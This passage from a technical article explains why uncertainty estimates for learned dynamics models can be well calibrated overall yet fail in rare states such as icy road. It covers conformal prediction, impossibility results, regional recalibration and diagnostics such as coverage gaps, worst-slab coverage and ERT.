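| 20% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | none | 90% | 98% |
| 2% | none | 50% | 90% |
| 1% | none | none | 80% |

Overall coverage alone cannot give a better bound, because all the misses may fall in one group. With 90% intervals, a group that makes up 2% of transitions can have zero coverage if coverage on the other 98% is 91.8%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A doctor's 95% intervals for the effect of a drug could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as slightly higher coverage among older patients made up for it.

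*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) proves a matching result for individual inputs. For any δ between 0 and 1, coverage is at least 1 − α/δ for all but a fraction δ of inputs. With 90% intervals (α = 0.1), at most 20% of inputs can have coverage below 50%, but the bound guarantees nothing for the worst 10%.

The bound also implies that an overall miss rate of αδ is enough to guarantee coverage of 1 − α in every group with a share of at least δ. For example, 99.8% coverage overall guarantees 90% coverage in every group with a share of 2% or more. The constant-width model reaches 99.8% with an interval of ±5.26 everywhere, which is the interval needed for 90% coverage on ice and 3.2 times as wide as the one needed on dry road.

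### Four definitions of calibration

Allen and colleagues use a general definition that covers both weak and strong kinds of calibration. It requires the PIT value to be uniform given some stated information:

P(F(Y) ≤ u | information) = u for every u between 0 and 1

The more information the condition includes, the harder it is for errors to cancel.

| Definition | Information | What it requires in the running example |
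|---|---|---|
| Marginal calibration as used here (in statistics, "probabilistic calibration") | None | The PIT values are uniform over all transitions, so 90% intervals cover 90% of them, and likewise at other levels |
| Auto-calibration | The forecast itself | Among transitions with the same predictive distribution, outcomes follow that distribution |
| Calibration within groups | The group | The PIT values are uniform on dry road and uniform on ice |
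| Calibration at every input | The full state and action | The predictive distribution is the true one in each state, for each action |

A model that is calibrated at every input also satisfies the other three definitions.

Other definitions use only part of the forecast as information, and Resin and colleagues describe two that suit a cost limit. Threshold calibration requires that 20% of episodes with a stated 20% chance of exceeding the budget go over it, and likewise for every probability and budget. Quantile calibration requires that, among episodes with the same stated 95% quantile, 95% of costs are at or below it, and likewise at every level. Both are weaker than auto-calibration, and Resin and colleagues construct an example with six equally likely forecasts that satisfies both but is not auto-calibrated. They consider auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check for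 continuous outcomes.

### Biases that cancel

Gneiting and colleagues devised an "unfocused forecaster" that is probabilistically calibrated even though every one of its forecasts is biased. Probabilistic calibration means that its PIT values are uniform over all cases. Each outcome is Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. The forecaster knows μ but tosses a coin. On heads, it forecasts an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means μ and μ + 1. On tails, the means are μ and μ − 1. Half of the forecasts are therefore too high and half are too low.

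To see why the PIT values are uniform, measure everything relative to μ, so that the two predictive distribution functions are

F₊(x) = ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x − 1)

F₋(x) = ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x + 1)

Replacing x by x − 1 in the formula for F₋ gives F₋(x − 1) = F₊(x). So if x is the p-quantile of the high forecast, x − 1 is the p-quantile of the low one. The outcome falls at or below x with probability Φ(x), and at or below x − 1 with probability Φ(x − 1). Each forecast occurs half of the time, so the overall share of outcomes at or below the stated p-quantile is

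½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x − 1) = F₊(x) = p

At the 95% level, the high forecast's quantile is 2.34 and the low forecast's is 1.34. Outcomes exceed the first in 1% of cases and the second in 9%, which averages to the stated 5%. If the quantile were used as an upper bound on cost, it would fail nearly twice as often as stated whenever the forecast was low. An engineer who checked only the coverage of the central 90% interval would not find the problem, even by examining the two kinds of forecast separately, because the interval covers exactly 90% of outcomes in both cases. Nearly all the misses in each case are at one end of the interval.

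Gneiting and colleagues note that biases that depend on conditions are frequent in practice, even if the coin in this example looks artificial. A dynamics model could be biased in one direction for the slower half of its transitions and in the other direction for the faster half, and its PIT histogram would be just as flat. A simple comparison of variances does expose the forecaster in the coin example. The average of its predictive distributions has a variance of 2.5, while the outcomes have an overall variance of 2, so it fails a separate requirement called marginal calibration.

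### An auto-calibrated forecast that ignores ice

Auto-calibration rules out the unfocused forecaster, because when that forecaster issues the high forecast, outcomes do not follow it. Auto-calibration does not rule out the constant-width model, which predicts the same mixture of 98% dry-road errors and 2% icy errors in every state. This model is auto-calibrated if the predicted position carries no information about the road surface.

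The stated probability of an error larger than 3 is 0.96% in every state. On dry road the true probability is 0.27%, and on ice it is 35%, or 36 times the stated value. The stated value is correct for a transition from the data whose road condition is unknown, but a driver who is already on ice needs the 35% figure.

So auto-calibration does not imply calibration on ice, nor does the reverse hold. If the unfocused forecaster tossed its coin independently of the road surface, its PIT values would be uniform on dry road and on ice separately, but it would still not be auto-calibrated.

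Resin and colleagues call auto-calibration the strongest definition of calibration that involves only forecasts and outcomes. The engineer therefore also has to record the road surface, or something that indicates it, to find out whether a model ignores ice.

### How learned models come to fail in rare states

Training minimises an average loss over the recorded transitions, so each state counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

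average loss = 0.98 × loss on dry road + 0.02 × loss on ice

If a network must output the same variance for every input, the negative log-likelihood is lowest when that variance is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10.24 = 1.18, which gives a standard deviation of 1.09. Ice makes up only 2% of transitions but contributes 17% of this variance because the errors there are large. Even so, the predicted standard deviation remains far below the 3.2 that would be correct on ice.

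A network that can output a separate variance for each surface does not need a single compromise value, and with unlimited data the weights would not matter. In practice, designers limit a network's size, penalise complexity or stop training early. The network may then fail to distinguish the two surfaces if doing so lowers the average loss too little. In the running example, distinguishing them lowers the average loss by 0.06. If ice made up only 0.2% of transitions, the reduction would be 0.007, and a mild penalty could outweigh it.

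Scarce data cause errors even without any compromise. A standard deviation estimated from n independent Gaussian errors has a relative error of about 1/√(2n). If about 20 of 1,000 transitions are on ice and the rest are on dry road, the relative error is about 16% for ice and 2% for dry road. A flexible network may also fit the 20 icy transitions so closely that its errors on them are small, and then learn a variance too low for new icy roads.

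Sometimes the inputs do not reveal the hazard. If the vehicle has no sensor that responds to ice, the best possible forecast from its inputs is the mixture described above. The model is then calibrated at every input it receives but still wrong on ice, and more training data will not help. A model can also lose information that its inputs contain. Wang and colleagues warn that models that compress observations into an internal state may merge situations that differ in how dangerous they are. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable the agent needs to choose a safe action.

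Finally, the engineer may apply a single correction to all states. Suppose a model correctly predicts a standard deviation of 1 on dry road but predicts 2 on ice, where the true value is 3.2. Its 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes on dry road and 69.6% on ice. Recalibrating with the single map of Kuleshov and colleagues widens every interval by about 1%, which brings overall coverage to 90% but raises coverage on ice only to 70.2%.

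*Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) proposes a correction that depends on the forecast. A second network takes a few quantiles of each predictive distribution and learns to predict the distribution of outcomes. With enough data, this produces auto-calibrated forecasts. In the example, the network would learn that outcomes have a standard deviation of 3.2 when the forecast gives 2, and coverage on ice would rise to 90%. The correction would not help the constant-width model, whose forecasts have the same shape on both surfaces.

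### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a popular way to correct intervals after training. It comes with a proof that marginal coverage will be right, whatever the model and whatever the noise. The steps are:

1. Divide the recorded transitions into a training set and a calibration set of n transitions, and fit a predictor m on the training set.
2. For each calibration transition, calculate the score Rᵢ = |yᵢ − m(xᵢ)|, the size of the prediction error.
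3. Find q, the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input x, state the interval m(x) ± q.

Suppose that n = 99 and the target is 90%, so that q is the 90th smallest calibration score. If the new transition comes from the same source as the calibration transitions, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts the outcome inside the interval. This argument requires the transitions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the condition fails when a policy steers the vehicle into new kinds of states.

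The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as test transitions, so coverage with a particular calibration set may be lower. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) bounds this risk. With 1,000 calibration transitions and a 90% target, there is a 95% chance that the true coverage is at least 88.4%.

None of this concerns where the misses occur. In the running example, with plenty of data, the method gives the constant-width model. A common variant divides each error by the model's stated standard deviation before ranking, which scales all the intervals by the same factor. It therefore can't correct a standard deviation that is too small only on ice. If the model states 2 there instead of 3.2, coverage on ice is again about 70%.

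### A robot on slippery ground

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) measures this effect in simulation. The robot moves in a plane by controlling its acceleration, and its state is its position and velocity. The dynamics model predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state and is correct on normal ground. On slippery ground, the robot moves 1.3 times as far as the model predicts for the same velocity, and its acceleration has 1.3 times the predicted effect.

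They compared four ways of forming 90% prediction regions on four maps. The first row below uses the unmodified model. The second uses split conformal prediction with one scaling factor for the whole map. The other two use a decision tree to divide the inputs into groups with similar error sizes, with a separate scaling factor for each group. One tree used the robot's position, velocity and action. The other used velocity, action and a compressed image of the ground ahead, and its calibration data came only from the other three maps.

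For each of several thousand state-action pairs, they simulated 10,000 next states and counted how many fell inside the region. They also calculated the smallest region with the model's own centre and shape that would have covered 90% of those states. The table gives the range over the four maps, with median volumes relative to that smallest region.

| Method | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Relative volume, normal | Relative volume, slippery |
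|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 6.4% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| One factor for the map | 100% | 62–72% | 40–53 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Factors by position, velocity and action | 91% | 93–94% | 1.06–1.11 | 1.11–1.14 |
| Factors by image, velocity and action | 91% | 91–94% | 1.00–1.05 | 1.11–1.15 |

The single factor made the regions far too large on normal ground and still too small on slippery ground. The volumes somewhat overstate the excess. The state has four dimensions, so a region with 50 times the necessary volume is about 2.7 times as long as necessary in each direction.

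If overall coverage was 90%, with 100% on normal ground and 62% on slippery ground, then slippery ground made up 26% of the data. On the map with 72% coverage, it made up 35%. Slippery ground was therefore common enough to influence the factor strongly. If it had made up only 2% of the data, making the regions about 3% longer in each direction would have restored 90% coverage overall, but coverage on slippery ground would have stayed close to 6.4%.

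The errors affected driving. Marques and Berenson ran a planner 30 times on each map and counted the runs in which the robot reached all its goals without a collision. With the uncorrected model, the success rates were 33%, 7%, 0% and 0%. With one factor for the whole map, every run failed because the enlarged regions overlapped obstacles in every plan the planner considered, so it could no longer distinguish good plans from bad ones. With either set of regional factors, every run succeeded.

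In another test, they removed the image and let the tree use only velocity and action, which did not distinguish slippery ground from normal ground. The tree therefore had to enlarge the regions on both surfaces. Coverage on slippery ground was 89% to 91%, but the regions on normal ground had 58 to 61 times the necessary volume.

In a more realistic simulation of snowy roads with camera images, the differences were smaller. Uncorrected coverage on ice was 57%. A single correction factor per map gave between 86% and 93% coverage on ice, but the prediction regions elsewhere were three to five times too large. Regional factors gave 90% to 92% coverage on both surfaces.

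The regional factors depend on the tree finding the right regions. Marques and Berenson report that some settings of the image compressor and the tree produced poor regions with coverage below the target. The method also assumes that the calibration data include ice and that ice is equally slippery everywhere.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Correcting by region ensures coverage on average within each region, but a region still contains many different states. A guarantee for each state would be better, but Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman in a 2014 paper on prediction bands, proved that this is impossible with a finite amount of data unless the intervals are infinitely long. The result assumes that the inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability, and that the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of the data.

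Suppose an engineer has 1,000 recorded transitions, and a tiny patch of the state space contains, on average, one transition in a million. About 99.9% of such data sets contain no transition from the patch. For those data sets, the method must give the same interval in the patch whether the errors there are one metre or a thousand kilometres. But the guarantee requires 90% coverage in the patch in both cases, so the interval must include outcomes at any distance, however large, in about 90% of data sets. The patch could be anywhere, so the same holds for almost every state.

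Barber and colleagues point out that a method can have 90% coverage at every input and still carry no information about the data. One such method returns an interval containing all possible outcomes 90% of the time, chosen at random, and an empty interval otherwise.

The theorem rules out any method whose calibration at every input follows from the data alone, with no assumptions about the road. A particular model can still be calibrated at every input, as the state-dependent model in the running example is. The theorem also does not apply to inputs that occur repeatedly. If the only input were a sensor reading of "dry" or "icy", the engineer could calculate a separate interval for each reading.

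Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be affordable. They required coverage of 1 − α in every group of inputs with a share of at least δ, without naming the groups in advance. As shown above, an overall miss rate of αδ achieves this. They proved that, for continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better. Let L(c) be the shortest average interval length that gives overall coverage c when the true distribution is known. Any method with the weaker guarantee has an average length of at least

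the minimum over t from 0 to 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − tα)] × L(1 − tαδ)

The parameter t allows for methods that sometimes return an empty interval to save length. At t = 1 the expression is L(1 − αδ), and other values usually save little. If α = 0.1, δ = 0.02, and errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every state, the interval ±1.645 already gives 90% coverage everywhere. But a method that must guarantee 90% coverage for every group of 2% or more, whatever the distribution, needs about ±3.09.

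The guarantee is so hard to meet because the groups can be arbitrary. One such group is all the inputs whose outcomes will turn out to be extreme. Nobody could identify this group in advance, but it is a legitimate set of inputs in any finite collection of transitions, because no two transitions share the same input when inputs are continuous. Barber and colleagues use this idea to show that the guarantee extends from groups of inputs to groups of input–outcome pairs. The method therefore has to cover 90% of even the 2% of pairs that its intervals are least likely to cover, which leaves room for hardly any misses overall.

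### What named groups and other assumptions recover

The guarantee becomes practical if the engineer defines the groups in advance. Vovk's method applies split conformal prediction to each group separately, using only that group's calibration transitions. Each group then has the stated coverage, whatever the distribution. One of Vovk's motivating examples is a predictor that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, so quoting a 5% error rate would mislead both groups.

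Each group must have enough data. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration transitions, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99. With 20 icy transitions, the width on ice is the 19th smallest error, and the average coverage over calibration sets is 19/21, or 90.5%. Coverage varies widely between sets, and in one set out of 20, the true coverage on ice would be below about 78%.

Groups may also overlap, for example "ice", "high speed" and "near the edge of the road". Barber and colleagues then calculate a width for each group and use the largest among the groups that contain the state. How well this works depends on the variety of the groups, measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. For balls in a space with d coordinates, it is d + 1. If the dimension is small compared with the number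 of calibration transitions in the smallest groups, the widths are close to the best possible for those groups. If it exceeds about twice the number of calibration transitions, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee requires widths as large as those needed to cover arbitrary groups. For most collections of groups, finding the largest width may also take too much computation.

Smoothness assumptions also help. If the distribution of errors changes gradually with the state, nearby transitions are informative about a state that nobody has visited. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, explains that under mild regularity conditions, coverage within small regions leads to coverage at every input as the amount of data grows. This result holds in the limit, so it guarantees nothing for a particular data set. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful at the edge of an ice patch,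 where grip changes abruptly with position. It is more plausible if the inputs include a measurement of grip.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, take a route that needs neither a few fixed groups nor smoothness. They treat the miss rate as a function of the state and limit a stricter average of it. Let a(x) be the miss rate near state x, averaged with weights that the engineer chooses. Ordinary conformal prediction keeps the plain average of the miss rate at or below α. Lee and Ren's method controls

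(average of a(x)ᵏ)^(1/k) ≤ α

and they concentrate on k = 2, the root mean square. High miss rates count for more in this average, so low ones elsewhere cannot fully offset them. The guarantee holds for finite data and any distribution. In their simulations, where ordinary conformal prediction already had even coverage, the new intervals were about as wide as the ordinary ones.

If the local averages do not mix a group of share p with other states, the group's coverage is at least 1 − α/p^(1/k). For 90% intervals and k = 2, coverage is at least 68% for a group with a 10% share and at least 29% for a group with a 2% share. The plain average guarantees no coverage for either group. The constant-width model would not meet this requirement, because its miss rates of 8.9% on dry road and 59.5% on ice have a root mean square of 12.2%, above the 10% limit. The state-dependent model's root mean square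 is exactly 10%.

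## Tests of coverage within regions of the state space

An engineer who suspects where a model might fail can sort the test transitions into groups, for example by road surface, speed or distance to the nearest obstacle, and calculate the coverage c_g of each group g.

The groups must depend on the inputs, not the outcomes. They can use variables that the model never receives, as Cherian and Candès point out in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023). Testers can therefore check the model's coverage on ice even if the vehicle has no ice sensor, as long as someone records the road surface during the test drives.

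The result depends heavily on the choice of groups. If ice is equally common at all speeds, the constant-width model covers 90% of transitions in every speed group, so grouping by speed hides the difference between 91.1% coverage on dry road and 40.5% on ice. Grouping by a rough proxy for surface, such as temperature, reveals part of the difference. If all the ice occurs in the coldest 10% of transitions, coverage in that group is 0.8 × 91.1% + 0.2 × 40.5% = 81%.

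With many groups, researchers usually report the coverage of the worst group or the coverage gap (CovGap), which Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, describe as one of the most common measures in the literature. For K groups and a stated coverage of 1 − α it is

CovGap = (1/K) Σ |c_g − (1 − α)|

The CovGap gives every group the same weight, however few transitions it contains. A weighted version replaces 1/K with the group's share of the data. When transitions are grouped by surface, the constant-width model has a CovGap of 0.253 but a weighted gap of 0.021. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reports the CovGap over object classes and the unweighted average of the classes' coverages. For the two surfaces, this average would be 66%.

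### How much data a group needs

Suppose that a group's stated coverage is c₀ and its true coverage is c₁. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the group contains about

n = [1.96 √(c₀(1 − c₀)) + 0.84 √(c₁(1 − c₁))]² / (c₀ − c₁)²

independent transitions. Telling 85% coverage from 90% takes about 315. If only 2% of transitions are icy, the engineer has to record some 16,000 transitions to collect that many on ice. Driving on ice deliberately avoids most of this effort, because coverage on ice does not depend on how often ice occurs. The test ice does have to resemble the ice that the vehicle will meet later.

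Detecting large coverage errors takes far less data. With 20 icy transitions, a model with 90% coverage misses five or more of them only 4% of the time, while the constant-width model does so more than 99.9% of the time. A drive of 1,000 steps is therefore usually enough to detect the constant-width model's poor coverage on ice, provided that icy transitions are tested separately.

These figures again assume independence. Ice patches differ in how slippery they are, so 20 steps on one patch provide less information than single steps on 20 patches. If misses within a patch have a correlation of 0.1 and each patch contributes 20 steps, the engineer needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many icy transitions, or about 915 from 46 patches.

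Small groups also inflate the CovGap. A group of n transitions with true coverage of 90% has an average absolute gap of about 0.24/√n by chance alone, or 0.054 for 20 transitions. Choosing the number of groups therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of bins in the ENCE, as *Colorful Pinball* (2025) notes for groups formed by clustering the inputs.

### Searching over many groups

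An engineer who tests many groups will find some that look bad by chance. If a model has exactly the stated coverage in 26 separate groups, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁶ = 74%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real faults harder to detect. With 20 groups, telling 85% coverage from 90% takes about 580 transitions per group instead of 315.

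A less strict method limits the share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the K groups by p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if the group's coverage is adequate. For a chosen limit q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/K, and flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false alarms is at most q. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this approach to find subgroups of people for whom a model performs badly.

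The p-values have to be accurate in small groups. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated four tests of whether the error in each of 26 separate groups exceeded a set tolerance. When combined with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, two of the tests raised far too many false flags at the group sizes tried. For coverage, an engineer can calculate the p-value exactly from the binomial distribution. With enough data, almost every group's coverage differs detectably from 90%, so it makes more sense to test whether coverage is below a tolerance such as 85%.

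Groups often overlap, as "ice", "high speed" and "ice at high speed" do, which makes their tests dependent. Cherian and Candès handle this with the bootstrap. They resample the test data many times with replacement and calculate how far each group's result moves from its original value. They scale these changes by group size and record the largest in each resample. The 95% quantile of these maxima gives a margin of error that holds for all groups at once. Groups below a chosen size, 1% of the data in their example, get much wider margins, because noise in tiny groups would otherwise dominate the maximum.

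They applied this to 90% prediction intervals for a synthetic dataset of 4,000 points with a single input between 0 and 5. The groups were all 1,275 ranges of the input with endpoints at multiples of 0.1. They could state with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2.

Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying groups in this way and flagging bad ones, and use the stricter guarantee for certification because wrongly certifying a group does more harm than wrongly flagging one. A safety case needs certification, since the absence of a flag on "ice at high speed" may only mean that the test drives included five such transitions, too few to reveal a problem.

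### Worst-slab coverage

Named groups are of no use against a hazard that nobody has thought of. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, therefore search the input space for the region with the lowest coverage. Their regions are slabs. A slab contains every input x for which

a ≤ v · x ≤ b

where v is a direction in the input space and a and b are two limits. If the inputs are speed and distance to the edge of the road, for example, a slab could contain all states in which speed minus twice the distance lies between 3 and 5. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage in any slab that holds at least a share δ of the data. In practice the search tries about 1,000 random directions and all sufficiently large slabs along each of them, usually with δ = 0.1.

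The minimum size limits what the search can find. Even if one of the inputs measured grip perfectly, a slab with 10% of the data would have to combine the icy 2% with 8% of dry transitions. Its coverage under the constant-width model would be 81%, the same as for the coldest 10% of transitions. Lowering δ to 0.02 would allow the search to isolate the ice, but the estimates would be much noisier.

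The noise matters because the search picks the minimum. For a perfect model, the measured coverage C_s of any one slab s averages 1 − α. The lowest value in a sample cannot exceed the value for any particular slab, so

E[min C_s] ≤ 1 − α

and the inequality is strict whenever different slabs come out lowest in different samples. With 1,500 test cases, the smallest slabs hold 150 cases each, and the measured coverage of each one has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. The lowest of 1,000 independent slabs of this size would average about 81%, although every slab has a true coverage of 90%.

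Cauchois and colleagues prove a bound on this error that grows with the number of inputs and shrinks as the slabs or the test set become larger. Braun and colleagues confirmed the effect by marking cases as covered at random, independently of the inputs. The reported worst-slab coverage fell as they added inputs, even though true coverage was the same everywhere.

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, remove the bias by finding the worst slab on 25% of the test cases and measuring its coverage on the other 75%. A perfect model then has coverage of 1 − α on average. But a slab can look worst in a small sample by chance, and the search may then miss the region where coverage is actually poor. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, found that the split version often gave values close to the stated level and could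 hide local failures. They kept the biased version as a diagnostic tool.

On nine real datasets, constant-width intervals had overall coverage between 89.5% and 90.4%, but Zhou and colleagues measured biased worst-slab coverages between 44% and 74%. Scaling the intervals by an estimate of the local error size raised worst-slab coverage to between 67% and 80%. On medical spending data, it rose from 44% to 80%. The absolute values are hard to interpret because a perfect model would also score below 90%. One could estimate a perfect model's score by randomly marking each of the same test cases as covered with probability 90%, repeating the search for the worst slab, and averaging over many repetitions.

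### The excess risk of the target coverage

Braun and colleagues replace the search over slabs with a classifier that estimates the probability of a hit from the inputs. If coverage is 90% in every state, nothing about the state helps to predict whether the interval will contain the outcome. A classifier that predicts hits and misses better than the constant 90% has therefore found a fault. Their measure is called the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT):

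1. Mark each test transition with Zᵢ = 1 if the outcome lies inside the interval and Zᵢ = 0 if it does not.
2. Divide the transitions into five parts, or folds.
3. For each fold, train a classifier h on the other four folds to predict Z from the inputs x.
4. On the fold left out, measure how much lower the classifier's penalty is than that of the constant 1 − α, and average over all transitions.

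For recorded drives, it seems wise to keep each drive in one fold. Otherwise the classifier could learn about individual misses from neighbouring steps.

Any proper scoring rule can serve as the penalty. The version that Braun and colleagues recommend uses only the side of 1 − α on which the prediction falls. For 90% intervals, a transition adds

Zᵢ − 0.9 if h(xᵢ) is above 0.9

0.9 − Zᵢ if h(xᵢ) is below 0.9

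to the total, which is then divided by the number of transitions. When the classifier predicts low coverage, a miss adds 0.9 and a hit subtracts 0.1. When it predicts high coverage, a hit adds 0.1 and a miss subtracts 0.9.

It is easy to see why the result is a lower bound. Let p(x) be the true coverage at x. If the classifier puts x on the correct side of 0.9, the expected contribution is |p(x) − 0.9|. If it chooses the wrong side, the contribution is −|p(x) − 0.9|. The expected ERT can therefore never exceed

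E|p(x) − 0.9|

the average gap between true and stated coverage, and it reaches this value only if the classifier is always on the correct side. A poor classifier makes the model look better than it is, never worse, apart from sampling error. The argument needs the held-out folds, because a classifier that had already seen a transition's mark could simply reproduce it.

If the penalty is the squared error (h(x) − Z)², the same procedure gives a lower bound on the average of (p(x) − 0.9)². The classifier must then estimate the coverage itself accurately, which usually takes more data.

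#### A test in eight dimensions

Braun and colleagues compared the measures on two sets of prediction intervals, using 1,500 synthetic test cases. Each case had eight inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1. The outcome was Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 + |x₁| + x₁², so it depended only on the first input, x₁. One set of intervals had constant width, set by split conformal prediction on 3,000 other cases. By calculation, these intervals cover nearly all outcomes where x₁ is close to 0, but only about 66% where x₁ is −1 or 1. The other set used the true quantiles and so had 90% coverage at every input.

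| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Perfect intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average gap | 0.098 | 0 |
| ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| CovGap over clusters of inputs | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Coverage of the worst cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |

The ERT was close to the truth in both cases. Its small negative value is within sampling error, which had a standard deviation of 0.009 over repetitions. The CovGap hardly differed between the two sets of intervals, and both values look like noise. For their cluster-based classifier, Braun and colleagues set the number of clusters to the fourth root of the number of cases. Their rule would give about six clusters of 250 cases, and chance alone produces a CovGap of 0.015 with six clusters of that size. In eight dimensions, each of the six clusters contains a wide range of values of x₁, so high and low coverage cancel within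 it.

Worst-slab coverage indicated a serious fault in both the perfect intervals and the constant-width ones, and it was still unreliable with 50,000 test cases. Measures that relate coverage to interval width could not detect the fault in the constant-width intervals, because their width never changes.

This test is much easier than finding ice because coverage was too low for about 40% of the inputs. A harder test by the same group is closer to that problem. The standard deviation was 0.5 except in ten narrow strips, each with 2% of the data, where it was 1.5. Constant-width intervals cover about 57% of outcomes in the strips. With 3,000 test cases, or about 60 per strip, the classifier tracked the local drops in coverage, but clustering did not detect them.

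#### The choice of classifier

Braun and colleagues also compared classifiers on eight real datasets, using constant-width intervals. The true gap is unknown for real data, so they expressed each result as a percentage of the largest value any classifier reached at any sample size. The figures below are averages over datasets and sample sizes.

| Classifier | Type | Gap recovered | Squared gap recovered | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
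|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv1.1 | Pretrained network for tables | 72.7% | 54.0% | 16.0 (GPU) |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | Pretrained network for tables | 72.1% | 49.7% | 9.2 (GPU) |
| CatBoost | Boosted decision trees | 70.3% | 49.0% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM | Boosted decision trees | 68.9% | 46.4% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | Averaged decision trees | 67.3% | 36.9% | 4.4 |
| ExtraTrees | Averaged decision trees | 66.5% | 30.3% | 3.4 |
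| Clusters | Average within each cluster | 33.7% | 10.5% | 0.2 |

They recommend LightGBM because it is fast and loses little. Clustering, the basis of the usual CovGap, recovered about half as much as any other method.

An ERT near zero can mean that coverage is even or that the classifier is too weak. *Colorful Pinball* calculates ERT with logistic regression, whose predicted probability can only rise or only fall as an input increases. In the eight-dimensional test, coverage was high in the middle of x₁ and low at both ends. Logistic regression on the raw inputs cannot represent this pattern, so it would have detected almost none of the variation in coverage.

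### Separating undercoverage from overcoverage

Pernot calls underestimated uncertainty potentially dangerous and overestimated uncertainty wasteful. A single average gap mixes the two. Zhou and colleagues separate them in their Conditional Validity Index (CVI). They too train a classifier to estimate the coverage at each input, then correct its probabilities by isotonic regression. If η(x) is the result, the index for n test cases is

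CVI = (1/n) Σ |η(xᵢ) − (1 − α)|

The coverage error is the sum of an undercoverage part, from cases where the coverage η(x) is below the target 1 − α, and an overcoverage part, from the rest. The ERT can be split the same way. Replacing every prediction above 1 − α with 1 − α leaves the undercoverage part, and replacing every prediction below 1 − α leaves the overcoverage part. Braun and colleagues tested this on intervals with exactly 90% coverage at every input, against a target of 80%, and found the correct values of 0.10 for overcoverage and zero for undercoverage.

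If overall coverage is exactly right, the two parts are equal, because the gaps above and below the target must cancel. The split is therefore less informative for recalibrated models. In the running example, a perfect classifier would give the constant-width model an undercoverage of 0.0099 and an overcoverage of 0.0107.

Zhou and colleagues also use two numbers that are more useful here, the share of cases with coverage below the target and the average shortfall among those cases. For the constant-width model these are 2% and 0.495. They also plot the estimated coverages from lowest to highest. The constant-width model's curve would be at 40.5% for the first 2% of cases and at 91.1% for the rest.

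On real data from a bike-sharing scheme, constant-width intervals had the right overall coverage, but the classifier detected undercoverage during commuting hours, when coverage fell below 60% on warm days. Intervals built from predicted quantiles largely removed this undercoverage.

The CVI lacks the ERT's protection against a bad classifier. It uses the estimates η(x) directly, without checking them against held-out marks, so random variation in η(x) raises the index even for a perfect model. Zhou and colleagues prove that the index approaches the true average gap as the amount of data grows, if the classifier's estimates converge to the true coverages. They also found that logistic regression can hide local failures.

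They advise using at least 400 evaluation cases, based on simulations in which the noise varied across the whole input space and they ranked prediction methods by the index. On the icy road, 400 transitions would include about eight on ice.

### Why frequency hides rare failures

The average gap, whether estimated by ERT, the CVI or a weighted CovGap, counts each state in proportion to how often it occurs. If the target coverage is 90%, a region with 1% of the data and no coverage adds only 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 to the average gap. A model with 89.1% coverage in every state has the same average gap but is nearly harmless.

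For the constant-width model, the exact value is

0.98 × 0.011 + 0.02 × 0.495 = 0.021

About half of the ERT comes from slight overcoverage on dry road. With 1,000 independent transitions, the ERT has a standard error of about 0.0095, so even a classifier that identifies ice perfectly gives a value only about two standard errors above zero. A classifier that misses the ice and predicts high coverage everywhere gives an expected ERT of less than 0.001. The direct count on the 20 icy transitions in the same data would almost certainly have revealed the fault.

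Other ways of averaging make the fault easier to see. The table uses the exact coverages of the two example models:

| Measure | Constant-width | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, weighted by frequency | 0.021 | 0 |
| Undercoverage part of this gap | 0.010 | 0 |
| Root mean squared gap | 0.071 | 0 |
| CovGap over the two surfaces | 0.253 | 0 |
| Coverage on the worst surface | 40.5% | 90% |
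| Miss rate with ice weighted 50 times | 34% | 10% |

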